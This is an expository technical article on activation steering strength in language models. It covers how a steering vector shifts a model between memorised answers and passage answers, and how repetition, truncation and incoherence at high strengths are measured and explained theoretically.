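# Steering strength in language models: the trade-off between following the context and degenerate output

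## What steering strength is and how it moves a model between memory and context

Steering strength is the number that sets how hard activation steering pushes on a language model. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations while it generates text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) lists refusal, hallucination and flattery of the user among the behaviours that researchers have steered this way. Steering can also shift a model between relying on the facts it learned in training and relying on the text in its prompt. A moderate strength makes more answers follow the prompt, but too high a strength makes the output degenerate.

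In *ContextFocus*, Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, a one-line passage naming Brian Niccol as chief executive of Starbucks, then asked who held that post. Without steering, the model gave the memorised answer, the one it learned in training. It said that Kevin Johnson held the post and that Niccol ran Chipotle. Niccol took over Starbucks in 2024, after the model's training data ended. With a steering strength of 1 or 2, the model gave the context answer, the one stated in the supplied text, which was "Brian Niccol".

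A prompt of this kind contains a knowledge conflict. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) defined this as a contradiction between contextual information and learned information. Papers usually call the learned information parametric knowledge, because the model stores it in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict from contradictions between supplied passages and from a model contradicting itself when a user rephrases a question.

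Whether a model should answer from the context or from memory depends on the use. A company that feeds its current documents to a chatbot wants the context answer, while someone whose search tool has just retrieved a fabricated web page is better off with the memorised one. The same steering vector can serve both, since a negative strength steers the model in the opposite direction.

### The addition inside the model

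A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector of numbers, the activation, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. Every layer computes a correction and adds it to the activation. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Part of each correction comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and part from a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

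Steering inserts one more addition into the sum, at a layer the operator chooses:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength and h' is the activation that the later layers receive. Some papers write m or λ for α. At α = 0 the activation doesn't change, and doubling α doubles the distance it moves.

Steering assumes that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space, a hypothesis many researchers share. If "rely on the passage" is such a direction, moving an activation along it should make the model rely on the passage more. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2025) detected signals of the conflict between memory and context in the activations of the middle layers, which is some evidence that models represent the conflict itself.

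### Building the steering vector

Researchers usually compute v as a difference of means. They run two sets of prompts through the model, one for each of two opposed behaviours, and record the activations at one layer. They then average the activations within each set and subtract one mean from the other. For example, if each activation had only two numbers and the means were (3, 1) and (1, 2), v would be (2, −1), and a strength of 2 would add (4, −2) to an activation. Early work used the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. Averaging over many pairs cancels much of what is peculiar to any one of them.

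In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare pairs of prompts. In their example, the clean prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the conflict prompt puts a false sentence, that the capital is Lyon, before the same question. They kept only items where the model answered the clean question correctly in five wordings and then switched to the false answer when the passage was added, so that each pair records a switch from memory to context. They averaged the activations at the last token of each type of prompt and subtracted the conflict mean from the clean mean. Their vector therefore points toward memory, and a negative α pushes the model toward the context.

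The movement between context and memory can be gradual. One test question asks when the first Ninja Turtles came out, after a passage that gives the wrong year. Llama-3.1-8B at first followed the passage and answered 1999. At an intermediate strength, it wrote that the first comic appeared in 1984, not 1999. At a higher strength, it answered just 1984.

A vector built this way may carry more than the choice of source, because the conflict prompt differs from the clean one both in containing a falsehood and in containing a passage at all. Lou and colleagues checked this by building two other vectors, one from passages that agreed with the true answer and one from irrelevant passages. On one test set, the conflict vector raised the share of memorised answers from 15.9% to 86.5%, while the other two raised it to 72.6% and 74.0%. The three vectors also had similar directions, with cosine similarities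 of 0.87 to 0.90, where 1 means identical. So a large part of the effect seems to come from whether the prompt contains a passage, and the contradiction adds a smaller part.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, point out that successful steering does not establish that the unedited model uses the same direction to choose its source. To test whether it does, they took matched prompts whose passages had high or low authority and swapped the naturally occurring values along such directions between them. The swap reproduced 30% to 68% of the shift in source choice that authority caused. This is good evidence that models use these directions, but something else also accounts for a good part of the choice.

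### Test sets made by changing the answer in a passage

To see whether a model follows its memory or the context, researchers need questions where they know what answer each source would give. They create these by changing the true answer in a passage to a different one.

Longpre and colleagues started from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions with passages that answer them. Their software finds answers that are people, dates, numbers, organisations or places, and replaces every mention in the passage with another answer of the same type. For example, in a passage about the American declaration of war on Germany in April 1917, "Taiwan" replaces "Germany" and becomes the context answer to a question about whom the United States fought. Later papers call the resulting test set NQ-Swap. Human graders found 84% of the replacements fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

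Swapping only the answer in a passage can make it contradict the rest of the text. In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) cite a passage that names Patrick Denham as the founder of Victoria's Secret but still calls his wife Gaye Raymond, because the real founder was Roy Raymond. They checked a sample of swapped passages by hand and found such mismatches in 27.5%. For their own dataset, MacNoise, they had GPT-4 rewrite each passage so that it still addressed the question, kept a similar length and no longer supported the true answer. They found no mismatches in a sample of these rewrites, and the rewrites misled models more than the swaps did. When they altered 35% of the passages given to GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell from 50.4% to 22.7% with swaps and to 16.0% with rewrites.

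In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built the ConFiQA benchmark in the opposite order. They took facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, so that models would probably know them, had GPT-4 write a true passage around each fact, and only then replaced the answer and its aliases. The benchmark has three subsets of 6,000 items each. Questions in the first depend on a single altered fact. Questions in the other two require a chain of two to four facts, with one altered in the second subset and all altered in the third. One item asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore held citizenship. The memorised facts lead to Charles III, but the altered passages make Moore an American and Željko Komšić the president of the United States.

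An altered passage creates a conflict only if the model already knew the true answer. Lou and colleagues therefore discard questions that a model gets wrong without the passage. Anand and colleagues instead evaluate on random samples of ConFiQA and rely on its popular subjects. Without that filter, a model may fail to give the true answer to some questions because it never knew it, which makes rates from different papers hard to compare even before steering.

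### Counting the answers

Three numbers summarise a test run. The share of responses that give the context answer is p_s, where s stands for "substitute". The share that give the memorised answer is p_o, for "original". The third is the memorisation ratio:

MR = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

It measures how often the model sticks to memory among the responses that give one of the two answers. For unsteered Llama-3.1-8B on ConFiQA's single-fact questions, Anand and colleagues report a p_s of 35.27% and a p_o of 32.33%, so MR is 32.33 / 67.60, or 47.8%. (The letters MR also label ConFiQA's second subset, for "multi-hop reasoning", which has nothing to do with the ratio.)

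Unsteered models differ widely on these measures. On the same kind of question, Bi and colleagues found a p_s of 61.5% for Llama-2-7B and 12.1% for GPT-4o, whose MR was 82.5%. Among the models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, larger and more recent ones tended to follow the passage less.

MR leaves out every response that matches neither answer, which matters for steering. Suppose one setting gives a p_s of 60% and a p_o of 20%, and another gives 15% and 5%. Both have an MR of 25%, but in the second case 80% of responses match neither answer. A lower MR is therefore an improvement only if p_s has not dropped too.

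The rates also depend on how the software matches strings. A response such as "the official language is French, not Irish" contains both answers but rejects one. Bi and colleagues therefore exclude from p_s any response that negates the context answer or also gives the original one. Lou and colleagues search the first 256 tokens and sort responses into memorised only, context only, both, or neither, and they keep the last two groups in the total. They compared this sorting with that of a language model judge on 100 outputs from each of four test sets, and the proportions were close but not equal. On MacNoise, string matching put 1% of outputs under "both" and 17% under "neither", while the judge put 8% and 13%. Differences of a few percentage points between two strengths can therefore result from the matching method.

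### Why a strength of 2 and a strength of 30 do not compare

Anand and colleagues settled on a strength of 2. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, used +30 to restore memorised answers and −3 to induce copying from the context. The two teams' strengths are not directly comparable, because the second team built its vector from a different contrast and added it elsewhere in the text, in smaller models. To build the vector, they took the mean activation for sentences that mention a false answer in passing and subtracted the mean for sentences that assert it about the subject of the question.

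| Study | Vector | Positive strength pushes toward | Tokens steered | Strengths used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Instruction, passage and question, minus question alone | Context | Every token after the prompt | 2 |
| Lou and colleagues | Question alone, minus passage and question | Memory | Last token of the prompt | 1.6 to 3.0 toward memory, −1.0 to −2.0 toward context, on four test sets |
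| Farahani and colleagues | Irrelevant sentence, minus relevant sentence | Memory | Mainly the false answer's tokens in the passage | +30 toward memory, −3 toward context |

The sign also changes meaning from row to row. The size of the strength depends on the length of v (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). When v is a difference of means, its length depends on the two sets of prompts. Some papers leave v at that length, and others first rescale it to length 1, which changes the strength needed for the same push.

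The activation being steered has a length too, which varies by layer and by model. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a model that reads images and text, measured mean activation lengths of about 244 to 391 across three neighbouring layers, and steering vectors of length 33 to 59. If a strength of 1 means one vector length, the push is roughly a seventh as long as the activation. If it means one activation length, the push is about seven times larger, which the study reasons is enough to produce degenerate text. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) adds that activations grow longer as models get bigger, although papers conventionally report strength in raw units.

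Dividing one length by the other removes much of the problem. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines relative strength as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of unsteered activations at that layer:

relative strength = |α| × (length of v) / (typical length of h)

If a hypothetical vector has length 4, a typical activation has length 20 and the strength is 2, the added vector has length 8 and the relative strength is 8 / 20 = 0.4. A team that rescaled the same vector to length 1 would report a strength of 8 for an identical push. At a layer where activations have length 50, the original vector at strength 2 would have a relative strength of only 0.16, and would need a strength of 5 to reach 0.4. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, a relative strength of 0.4 turns the activation by about 22 degrees, and a relative strength of 1 turns it by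 45.

Raj used the measure to apply the same push of 0.20 at seven depths in four models, scaling the push to the average activation length in each layer. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, instead scale it to the length of each steered token's own activation.

The same relative strength can have different effects. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), typical activation length in a 2-billion-parameter model rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24, near the output. The study's push scaled with that length, so the same settings pushed about 2.5 times harder in absolute terms, though apparently no harder as a fraction of the activation. Coherence collapsed. Relative strength also doesn't account for how many tokens receive the vector. At a relative strength of 0.4, steering every token of a thirty-token answer applies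 thirty pushes, compared with one for steering only the last token of the prompt.

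## How repetition, truncation and incoherence are measured

A response can contain the expected answer and still be unusable, so researchers score the quality of the text separately from the answer. When Farahani and colleagues raised their steering strength to 100 in either direction, the text degenerated, but its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the expected answer, often stayed high.

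At a steering strength of 3, Llama-3.1-8B failed in different ways on two questions. Anand and colleagues gave the model a passage about the first Harry Potter book and asked about a prophecy in a later one. The output began normally, reached "the boy who is born from" and then repeated "mother's" over and over. At a strength of 2, the model replied that the passage mentions no prophecy. When they asked who runs Starbucks, the model answered "Brian Nic" at a strength of 3 and gave Brian Niccol's full name at a strength of 2.

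### The local loop rate

Anand and colleagues devised the local loop rate to detect outputs like the first one. It is a score from 0 to 1 for immediate repeats of phrases of one, two or three tokens. For each phrase length k, the software moves through the output and checks whether the k tokens starting at position i match the next k tokens:

(tᵢ, …, tᵢ₊ₖ₋₁) = (tᵢ₊ₖ, …, tᵢ₊₂ₖ₋₁)

The repetition rate rₖ is the share of positions where they match. The final score is a weighted average of the three rates:

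local loop rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

Anand and colleagues give single-token repeats the heaviest weight because they consider these the most damaging to fluency. They flag an output as visibly degraded if its score exceeds 5%. They do not state the weights, so the calculations here use illustrative values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These calculations count only positions where two phrases of length k fit.

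Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, commonly divide "mother's" into "mother" and "'s", which makes the fragment "born from mother's mother's mother's mother's" ten tokens long.

- **k = 1:** no token equals the next one, so r₁ = 0.
- **k = 2:** pairs match at five of the seven possible positions, so r₂ = 5/7, or 0.71.
- **k = 3:** no group of three matches the next three, so r₃ = 0.

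The score is 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.21, about four times the threshold. If the tokeniser kept "mother's" whole, r₁ would be 3/5 and r₂ would be 1/3, and the same text would score 0.40. Loop rates from models with different tokenisers are therefore only roughly comparable.

The truncated name "Brian Nic" scores zero for repetition. If its tokens are "Brian" and "Nic", neither repeats, and two tokens are too few to contain a longer repeated sequence. The complete name also scores zero, so the score doesn't distinguish it from the truncated one.

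The score can also miss loops. If the eight looping tokens above came at the end of a 100-token output, r₂ would be 5/97 and the score about 0.015, too low to flag. A loop of four tokens or more can score zero however long it lasts. False alarms are less of a concern, since unsteered Llama-3.1-8B had an average score of about 0.0001 on ConFiQA's single-fact questions. But Anand and colleagues did not test the weights or the 5% threshold against human ratings, so the flagged share has no established link to what readers would reject.

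### Repeated phrases anywhere in the text

Other measures count repeats that are not adjacent, using n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) reports Rep-n, the fraction of n-grams in an output that recur. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) uses distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. A high Rep-n or a low distinct-2 indicates repetition.

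Writing "The answer is Paris" three times in a row gives twelve words and ten three-word sequences. Only four of those sequences are distinct, so if every occurrence after the first counts as a repeat, six are repeats and Rep-3 is 0.6. Four of the eleven two-word sequences are distinct, so distinct-2 is 0.36. The local loop rate is zero because the loop is four words long.

| Output | Local loop rate | Rep-3 | Distinct-2 |
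|---|---|---|---|
| "born from mother's mother's mother's mother's" | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| "The answer is Paris", three times | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| "Brian Nic" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Brian Niccol" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The truncated name gets a perfect score on all three. If a high steering strength makes some outputs loop and others stop early, the short outputs can improve the average and hide part of the damage.

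Braun and colleagues compared distinct-2 with a language model's fluency ratings, using 250 summaries and eleven steering strengths. Average distinct-2 fell from 0.93 without steering to 0.53 at a strength of 2, while average rated fluency fell from 0.98 to 0.45. The correlation across the eleven pairs of averages is about 0.98, so distinct-2 closely tracked the overall decline in rated fluency. This does not show that distinct-2 can separate good individual summaries from bad ones, and the ratings came from a model rather than people.

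Distinct-2 can also fall when the text has not degraded. It dropped from 0.93 to 0.88 as steering strength increased from 0 to 0.5, while rated fluency rose slightly. Braun and colleagues note that steering toward simpler language produces more repeated words because the vocabulary is smaller.

Generation settings also affect these scores. Eshraghi and colleagues apply a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to choose tokens it has already produced. Together with two limits on the steered activation, this penalty cut repetition to about a third in one test. A low Rep-n in such a set-up may be due more to the penalty than to a well-chosen steering strength.

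A model can also repeat itself from one response to the next. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues measured what fraction of the four-word sequences in each turn had appeared in an earlier turn of the conversation. They also counted sentences that closely resembled earlier ones in meaning. Both figures rise in any long conversation, so they also reported an unsteered model's scores for comparison.

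### Perplexity and the choice of scorer

Repetition measures do not detect nonsense made of varied words. Perplexity can, because it measures how improbable a language model finds each token given the tokens before it. If the scoring model gives the T tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_T, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the scoring model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

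Looping text can score well on perplexity, where lower is better. Language models continue patterns, so after several repeats of "mother's" another one becomes very likely. If a model gives each of ten ordinary tokens a probability of 0.2, their perplexity is 5. If the text then loops for another forty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the perplexity of the whole output drops to 1.4.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found perplexity unreliable as a measure of fluency. One problem is that it can be high for good writing in a complex style. In their comparison, a simpler measure, the type-token ratio, corresponded more closely to a judge model's fluency scores. This ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. For "The answer is Paris" written three times, it is 4/12,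 or 0.33.

A sharp rise in perplexity can still reveal some breakdowns, although a fall is not evidence that the text has improved. Eshraghi and colleagues found that perplexity rose sharply beyond a certain steering strength, along with repetition, and Farahani and colleagues saw large spikes at extreme strengths. Such outputs probably contain unlikely words as well as loops.

The result also depends on which model does the scoring. The steered model is a poor choice because steering also changes its predictions, so it may assign high probability to text that the steering vector has distorted. To avoid this, Macocco and colleagues score with a separate model, OLMo2-13B. Eshraghi and colleagues use GPT-2, a much older model from 2019. A separate model can still give well-written text a poor score if the content is newer than its training data. For example, a model trained before 2024 may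 assign low probability to a sentence saying that Brian Niccol runs Starbucks. Perplexities from different scorers cannot be compared directly.

A third option is the same model without steering. Herbster and colleagues give it the steered response and calculate the cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity:

H = −(1/T) × Σ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens, prompt)

Here yₜ is the token at position t and P is the unsteered model's probability for it. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a cross-entropy of 1.39. The measure shows how far the steered text departs from what the unsteered model would write, but steering is meant to cause some departure. The unsteered model gave a higher probability to Kevin Johnson as the head of Starbucks, so "Brian Niccol" would probably have high perplexity.

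Herbster and colleagues reduce this problem by changing the prompt used for scoring. They steered models toward honesty and compassion after a system prompt had told them to be dishonest or dismissive. When scoring the output, they replaced that prompt with one asking for the desired behaviour, and compared the result with that for the unsteered model's own response to the new prompt. A test of context steering could similarly score the output under an instruction to answer from the passage. They scored only the first 50 tokens so that differences in length would not distort the comparison, which means the score misses any loop that begins later.

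### Judge models and human raters

Researchers can also have a language model rate the text. Herbster and colleagues use GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to rate coherence from 0 to 100. Scores below 25 mean nonsensical or off-topic text, and scores of 85 or more mean fluent, well-organised text. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 2 on which "incomprehensible or repetitive" text gets 0, so the "mother's" loop should score 0. The instructions do not cover a response that stops mid-name, so the score for "Brian Nic" would depend on how the judge applied them.

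An LLM judge can score the same output differently from one run to the next. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, GPT-4o-mini rated 250 outputs three times, and its scores matched 87.6% of the time. This match rate measures the judge's consistency but not its accuracy.

Macocco and colleagues checked the judge more directly by rating about 1,200 outputs themselves on its scale of 0 to 2, without knowing which method had produced each text. For fluency, their score equalled the judge's on 1,004 of 1,188 outputs, differed by one point on 169 and by two on 15. Since most outputs might receive the same score anyway, they also calculated kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.62 for fluency. On a smaller shared set, kappa between the human raters averaged 0.82 across all their measures. The judge is a reasonable substitute for human raters when scores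 are averaged over many outputs, but it is less dependable on any single output.

Relevance was harder to judge, with a kappa of 0.456. The model gave full marks in 176 cases where the human rater gave one point. Many of these responses merely elaborated on the prompt, for example by defining belief in reply to "Explain a belief". Relevance is part of Herbster and colleagues' coherence score, so that score may be too high for such text.

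Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 steered outputs and got the same ranking of steering methods as their judge model, which supports using a judge to compare methods. But their ranking combined fluency with relevance and the strength of the intended effect, and a ranking cannot show at what score text becomes unusable.

A model can also score well on coherence and still repeat itself. In Herbster and colleagues' honesty conversations, all three steering methods kept coherence close to that of an unsteered, honest model, but the method that added the same vector to every token produced the most repetition from turn to turn.

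A small classifier takes less compute to run than a judge model. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one trained on sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English, and counts a text as fluent if it scores at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a classifier should detect broken grammar, but it might pass a text that repeats one grammatical sentence ten times.

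Human ratings also miss some faults, depending on what the raters see and what they are told. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), raters compared 35-word extracts, while judge models read texts of 1,024 tokens. The paper acknowledges that the human ratings could not cover coherence over longer stretches. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) told its raters not to penalise an incomplete final word or sentence, so a text ending in "Brian Nic" could receive full marks. This instruction makes sense when a token limit has cut the text off, but the resulting ratings cannot validate a measure of truncation.

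### Telling truncation from a short answer

Output length is the simplest sign of truncation. On ConFiQA, steering at a strength of 2 cut Llama-3.1-8B's average response from 31.2 tokens to 15.6, while Mistral-7B's fell only from 27.1 to 24.9. Anand and colleagues had asked for one-sentence answers and saw no noticeable damage at this strength. The unsteered model often used extra words to dispute the passage, as in the Starbucks example, where the steered model gave only the name. Length alone can hardly distinguish this intended brevity from a truncated answer such as "Brian Nic".

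Mean output length can hide truncation. If half the outputs stop after 2 tokens and half loop for 60, the mean is 31, almost the same as for the unsteered model. The full distribution of lengths would reveal both failures.

A more specific test uses the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to finish its response. At every step, the model assigns this token a probability, as it does for ordinary words. To check whether an output stopped too early, a researcher can feed it to the unsteered model and read the token's probability at that point. The probability should be high after "Brian Niccol" and very low after "Brian Nic", where the name is incomplete.

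Including the end-of-sequence token also makes perplexity sensitive to truncation. Suppose an output stops after "Brian Nic", and the unsteered model, under an instruction to follow the passage, gives those two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. Their perplexity is 1.2, which would suggest a good output. If the probability of stopping next is 0.001 and the calculation includes it, perplexity rises to about 11. Perplexity would still not detect an answer that ends at a natural point but leaves out half of what the user asked for. Anand and colleagues report output lengths but not the probability of stopping, so their results do not show how common premature endings were.

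The answer counts give indirect evidence. The share of outputs containing neither answer is:

neither = 1 − p_s − p_o

"Brian Nic" falls into this group because it does not contain the full name. Many outputs that loop before reaching an answer also fall into it. But the group is large even without steering, at 32.4% of outputs for Llama-3.1-8B on ConFiQA's single-fact questions. Some of these may be wrong answers, unrecognised spellings or refusals. For example, the unsteered model was given a passage naming *Oppenheimer* and asked which film won Best Picture in 2024, and it replied fluently that it had no information about the ceremony. Only an increase over the unsteered share suggests that steering has damaged the output, and someone has to read a sample to find the cause.

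The count also misses truncation after the answer. At a strength of 3, the model's reply to the same question was "Oppenheimer won Best Picture at the 2024". It contains the context answer and counts as a success, although the sentence is unfinished.

Sometimes the experimenter causes the truncation, because researchers usually set a maximum number of tokens and the software stops there even if the model hasn't finished. Macocco and colleagues allowed 100 tokens, Eshraghi and colleagues 128, and Braun and colleagues 50, 150 or 300 depending on the type of document. In one of Herbster and colleagues' tests, strong steering raised the average response from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, under a limit of 1,024. Many of those responses must have ended at or near the limit, and an unfinished last sentence in them would be a sign that the text ran on too long, not that it stopped early. Researchers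 can tell the two cases apart by recording whether each output ended with an end-of-sequence token or at the limit.

The token limit also affects repetition scores. If a model writes 20 normal tokens and then loops until the software stops it, the loop makes up 60% of a 50-token output and 93% of a 300-token one. A fair comparison of steering strengths therefore requires the same limit for each. Macocco and colleagues found that raising their limit to 300 tokens barely changed the relative differences in their measures.

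### The measures compared

A test of steering strength needs at least one measure each of repetition, truncation and general fluency, because text can score perfectly on any one of these and still fail another.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local loop rate | Immediate repeats of one to three tokens | Longer loops, short loops in long outputs, truncation, varied nonsense | Negligible |
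| Rep-n, distinct-n, type-token ratio | Repetition anywhere in an output | Truncation and varied nonsense; can penalise simple or long text | Negligible |
| Perplexity from an outside model | Garbled or improbable text | Clean loops; can penalise unusual but good writing | One run of the scoring model per output |
| Cross-entropy under the unsteered model | Departure from the model's normal writing | Clean loops and anything after the scored tokens; can penalise intended changes | One run of the unsteered model per output |
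| Acceptability classifier | Broken grammar | Possibly repeated but grammatical sentences | One run of a small model per output |
| Coherence score from a judge model | Incoherence and obvious repetition | Repetition across turns, and truncation if the instructions omit it | A response from a large model per output |
| Output length | Sudden shortening or runaway text | Whether a short answer is complete | Negligible |
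| End-of-sequence probability | Endings at improbable points | Loops, and incomplete answers that end naturally | Access to token probabilities and a run of the unsteered model |
| Share with neither answer | Answers lost through any kind of breakdown | Damage after the answer; also counts refusals and wrong answers | Test questions with both answers known |

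## What theory predicts as the strength grows

Theory offers an explanation for why increasing the steering strength first produces more answers that follow the context and then produces degenerate text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give the most detailed account. They derived how token probabilities change with steering strength in a simplified model and compared the results with eleven real language models.

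### The simplified model

The simplified model stores one vector for each context, meaning a sequence of tokens to continue. It multiplies this vector by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model has no attention or further layers, so steering changes every logit in proportion to α.

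Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that every token belongs to exactly one concept and each context contains tokens of a single concept. A token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of another concept. In their example, the vocabulary has nine letters, the concepts are lowercase, uppercase and Greek, and a context might be "aab". They also assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a fixed set of tokens.

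The steering vector is the usual difference of means, here between positive contexts, which show the target concept, and negative ones, which do not. How a token z responds to it depends on one number, which they call the log-odds:

M(z) = (mean of log p(z | c) over positive contexts) − (mean of log p(z | c) over negative contexts)

Suppose the positive contexts are lowercase and the negative ones uppercase. A lowercase letter that is ten times as likely after a positive context as after a negative one has M = log 10 = 2.3. An uppercase letter with the opposite pattern has M = −2.3, and a Greek letter, equally rare after both, has M = 0.

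Steering adds αM(z) to the logit of each token, apart from a constant that the softmax cancels. The steered probability is therefore:

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so a token with a positive M can still lose probability if the terms for other tokens grow faster.

### Three competing tokens

Suppose only three tokens can follow a prompt: the start of the memorised answer, the start of the context answer, and a filler token such as a hyphen. Their logits start at 2, 1 and −3, and each unit of strength changes them by −1, +1 and +2.

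| Strength α | Memorised token | Context token | Filler token | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.0001 |

The filler token starts with a probability of 1 in 200, but its odds relative to the context token grow by a factor of 2.7 with each unit of strength. At a strength of 5, the context token's probability is back to its initial value, and the filler token has replaced the memorised answer as the most likely alternative.

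Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this "bump". The slope of a token's probability is:

slope = p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M)

The average weights each token's M by its current probability. As α grows, probability moves to tokens with a higher M, so the average keeps rising. A token's probability rises while its M is above the average and falls once the average passes it. In the example, the average starts at −0.45 and reaches 1, the context token's M, at a strength of about 1.9, where that token's probability peaks. Only the tokens with the highest M rise throughout, and only those with the lowest M fall throughout. Tokens outside the target concept always peak at a lower strength than tokens inside it.

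A second result concerns F, the total probability of all tokens in a concept. As α grows, the concept's log-odds, log(F / (1 − F)), change at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. Under the assumptions, every target token has a positive M and every other token has an M of zero or less, so the target concept's log-odds always rise, at most in proportion to α. Its probability follows a tanh curve, an S-shape that flattens at both ends. The tanh form adds little information, because any probability is a tanh function of its own log-odds.

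The three-token example shows how this can happen while the answer disappears. The filler token has a positive M, so the theory would count it as part of the target concept. The joint probability of context and filler rises from 0.27 to more than 0.99, as predicted, while the context token's probability peaks and then falls. The memorisation ratio also keeps improving, because it ignores filler.

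The third result is about cross-entropy on ordinary text. For small strengths it grows with the square of α:

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × (variance of M) × α²

The variance here is an average over contexts. There is no term linear in α because a perfectly trained model is at the minimum of its loss, where a small step in any direction raises the loss by almost nothing. The variance in the example is 0.81, so a strength of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.004 and a strength of 0.2 by about 0.016. The formula is accurate only near zero; at a strength of 5 it gives an increase of 10.2, while the exact increase is 7.2.

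This law describes damage to text like the training data. On a conflict question, the operator wants an answer the model finds unlikely, and a small initial increase in strength helps. The negative log probability of the context token falls from 1.32 without steering to 0.17 at a strength of 2, then rises back to 1.31 at 5.

### Very large strengths

The fourth result concerns real transformers, which contain a step that the simplified model lacks. Before each block of layers, and again before computing the logits, a transformer normalises the activation, which rescales it to a standard length. If steering adds αv at one layer, the activation at the end of the stack is:

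h + αv + R(α)

Here R(α) is the sum of what the later layers add. Those layers receive only normalised inputs, so R(α) stays within a fixed bound, while αv grows without limit.

If we ignore R, rescaling the activations (3, 4) and (−2, 5) from two example prompts to length 1 gives (0.60, 0.80) and (−0.37, 0.93). If we first add the steering vector (1, 0) at a strength of 100, rescaling gives (0.999, 0.04) and (0.999, 0.05), which are almost the same. As the strength goes to infinity, the logits come to depend only on v, so the model's next-token probabilities become the same for every prompt. Cross-entropy therefore levels off, whereas in the simplified model it would keep growing.

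The argument applies separately at each steered position. Anand and colleagues steer every token after the prompt, which in the limit would remove the prompt's influence from every prediction after the first. Lou and colleagues steer only the last token of the prompt, so an extreme strength would determine the first generated token, but later tokens could still draw on the passage.

### From a fixed distribution to loops and early endings

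Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output stops depending on the prompt as the steering strength grows. They do not derive loops or truncation, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference from their result. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. If the probabilities are the same at every position, the output is one token repeated, such as a hyphen or a word. If that token is the end-of-sequence token, the response stops at once. Random sampling gives a less regular version of the same failure. For example, if the end-of-sequence token has a probability of 0.1 at every step, responses average nine tokens before it, whatever the question.

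The "mother's" loop alternates between two tokens. Greedy decoding cannot produce this from a single fixed distribution, but it can if the next token depends only on the previous one. Each token then has one fixed successor. Because the vocabulary is finite, the output must either reach the end token or return to a token it has already used and repeat the same cycle until the token limit. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam et al., 2020) studies models of this kind and shows that its measure of repetition can grow without bound under greedy decoding. Raising the probability of the end token lowers the paper's upper bound on repetition, which suggests that a steered model may end early instead of looping.

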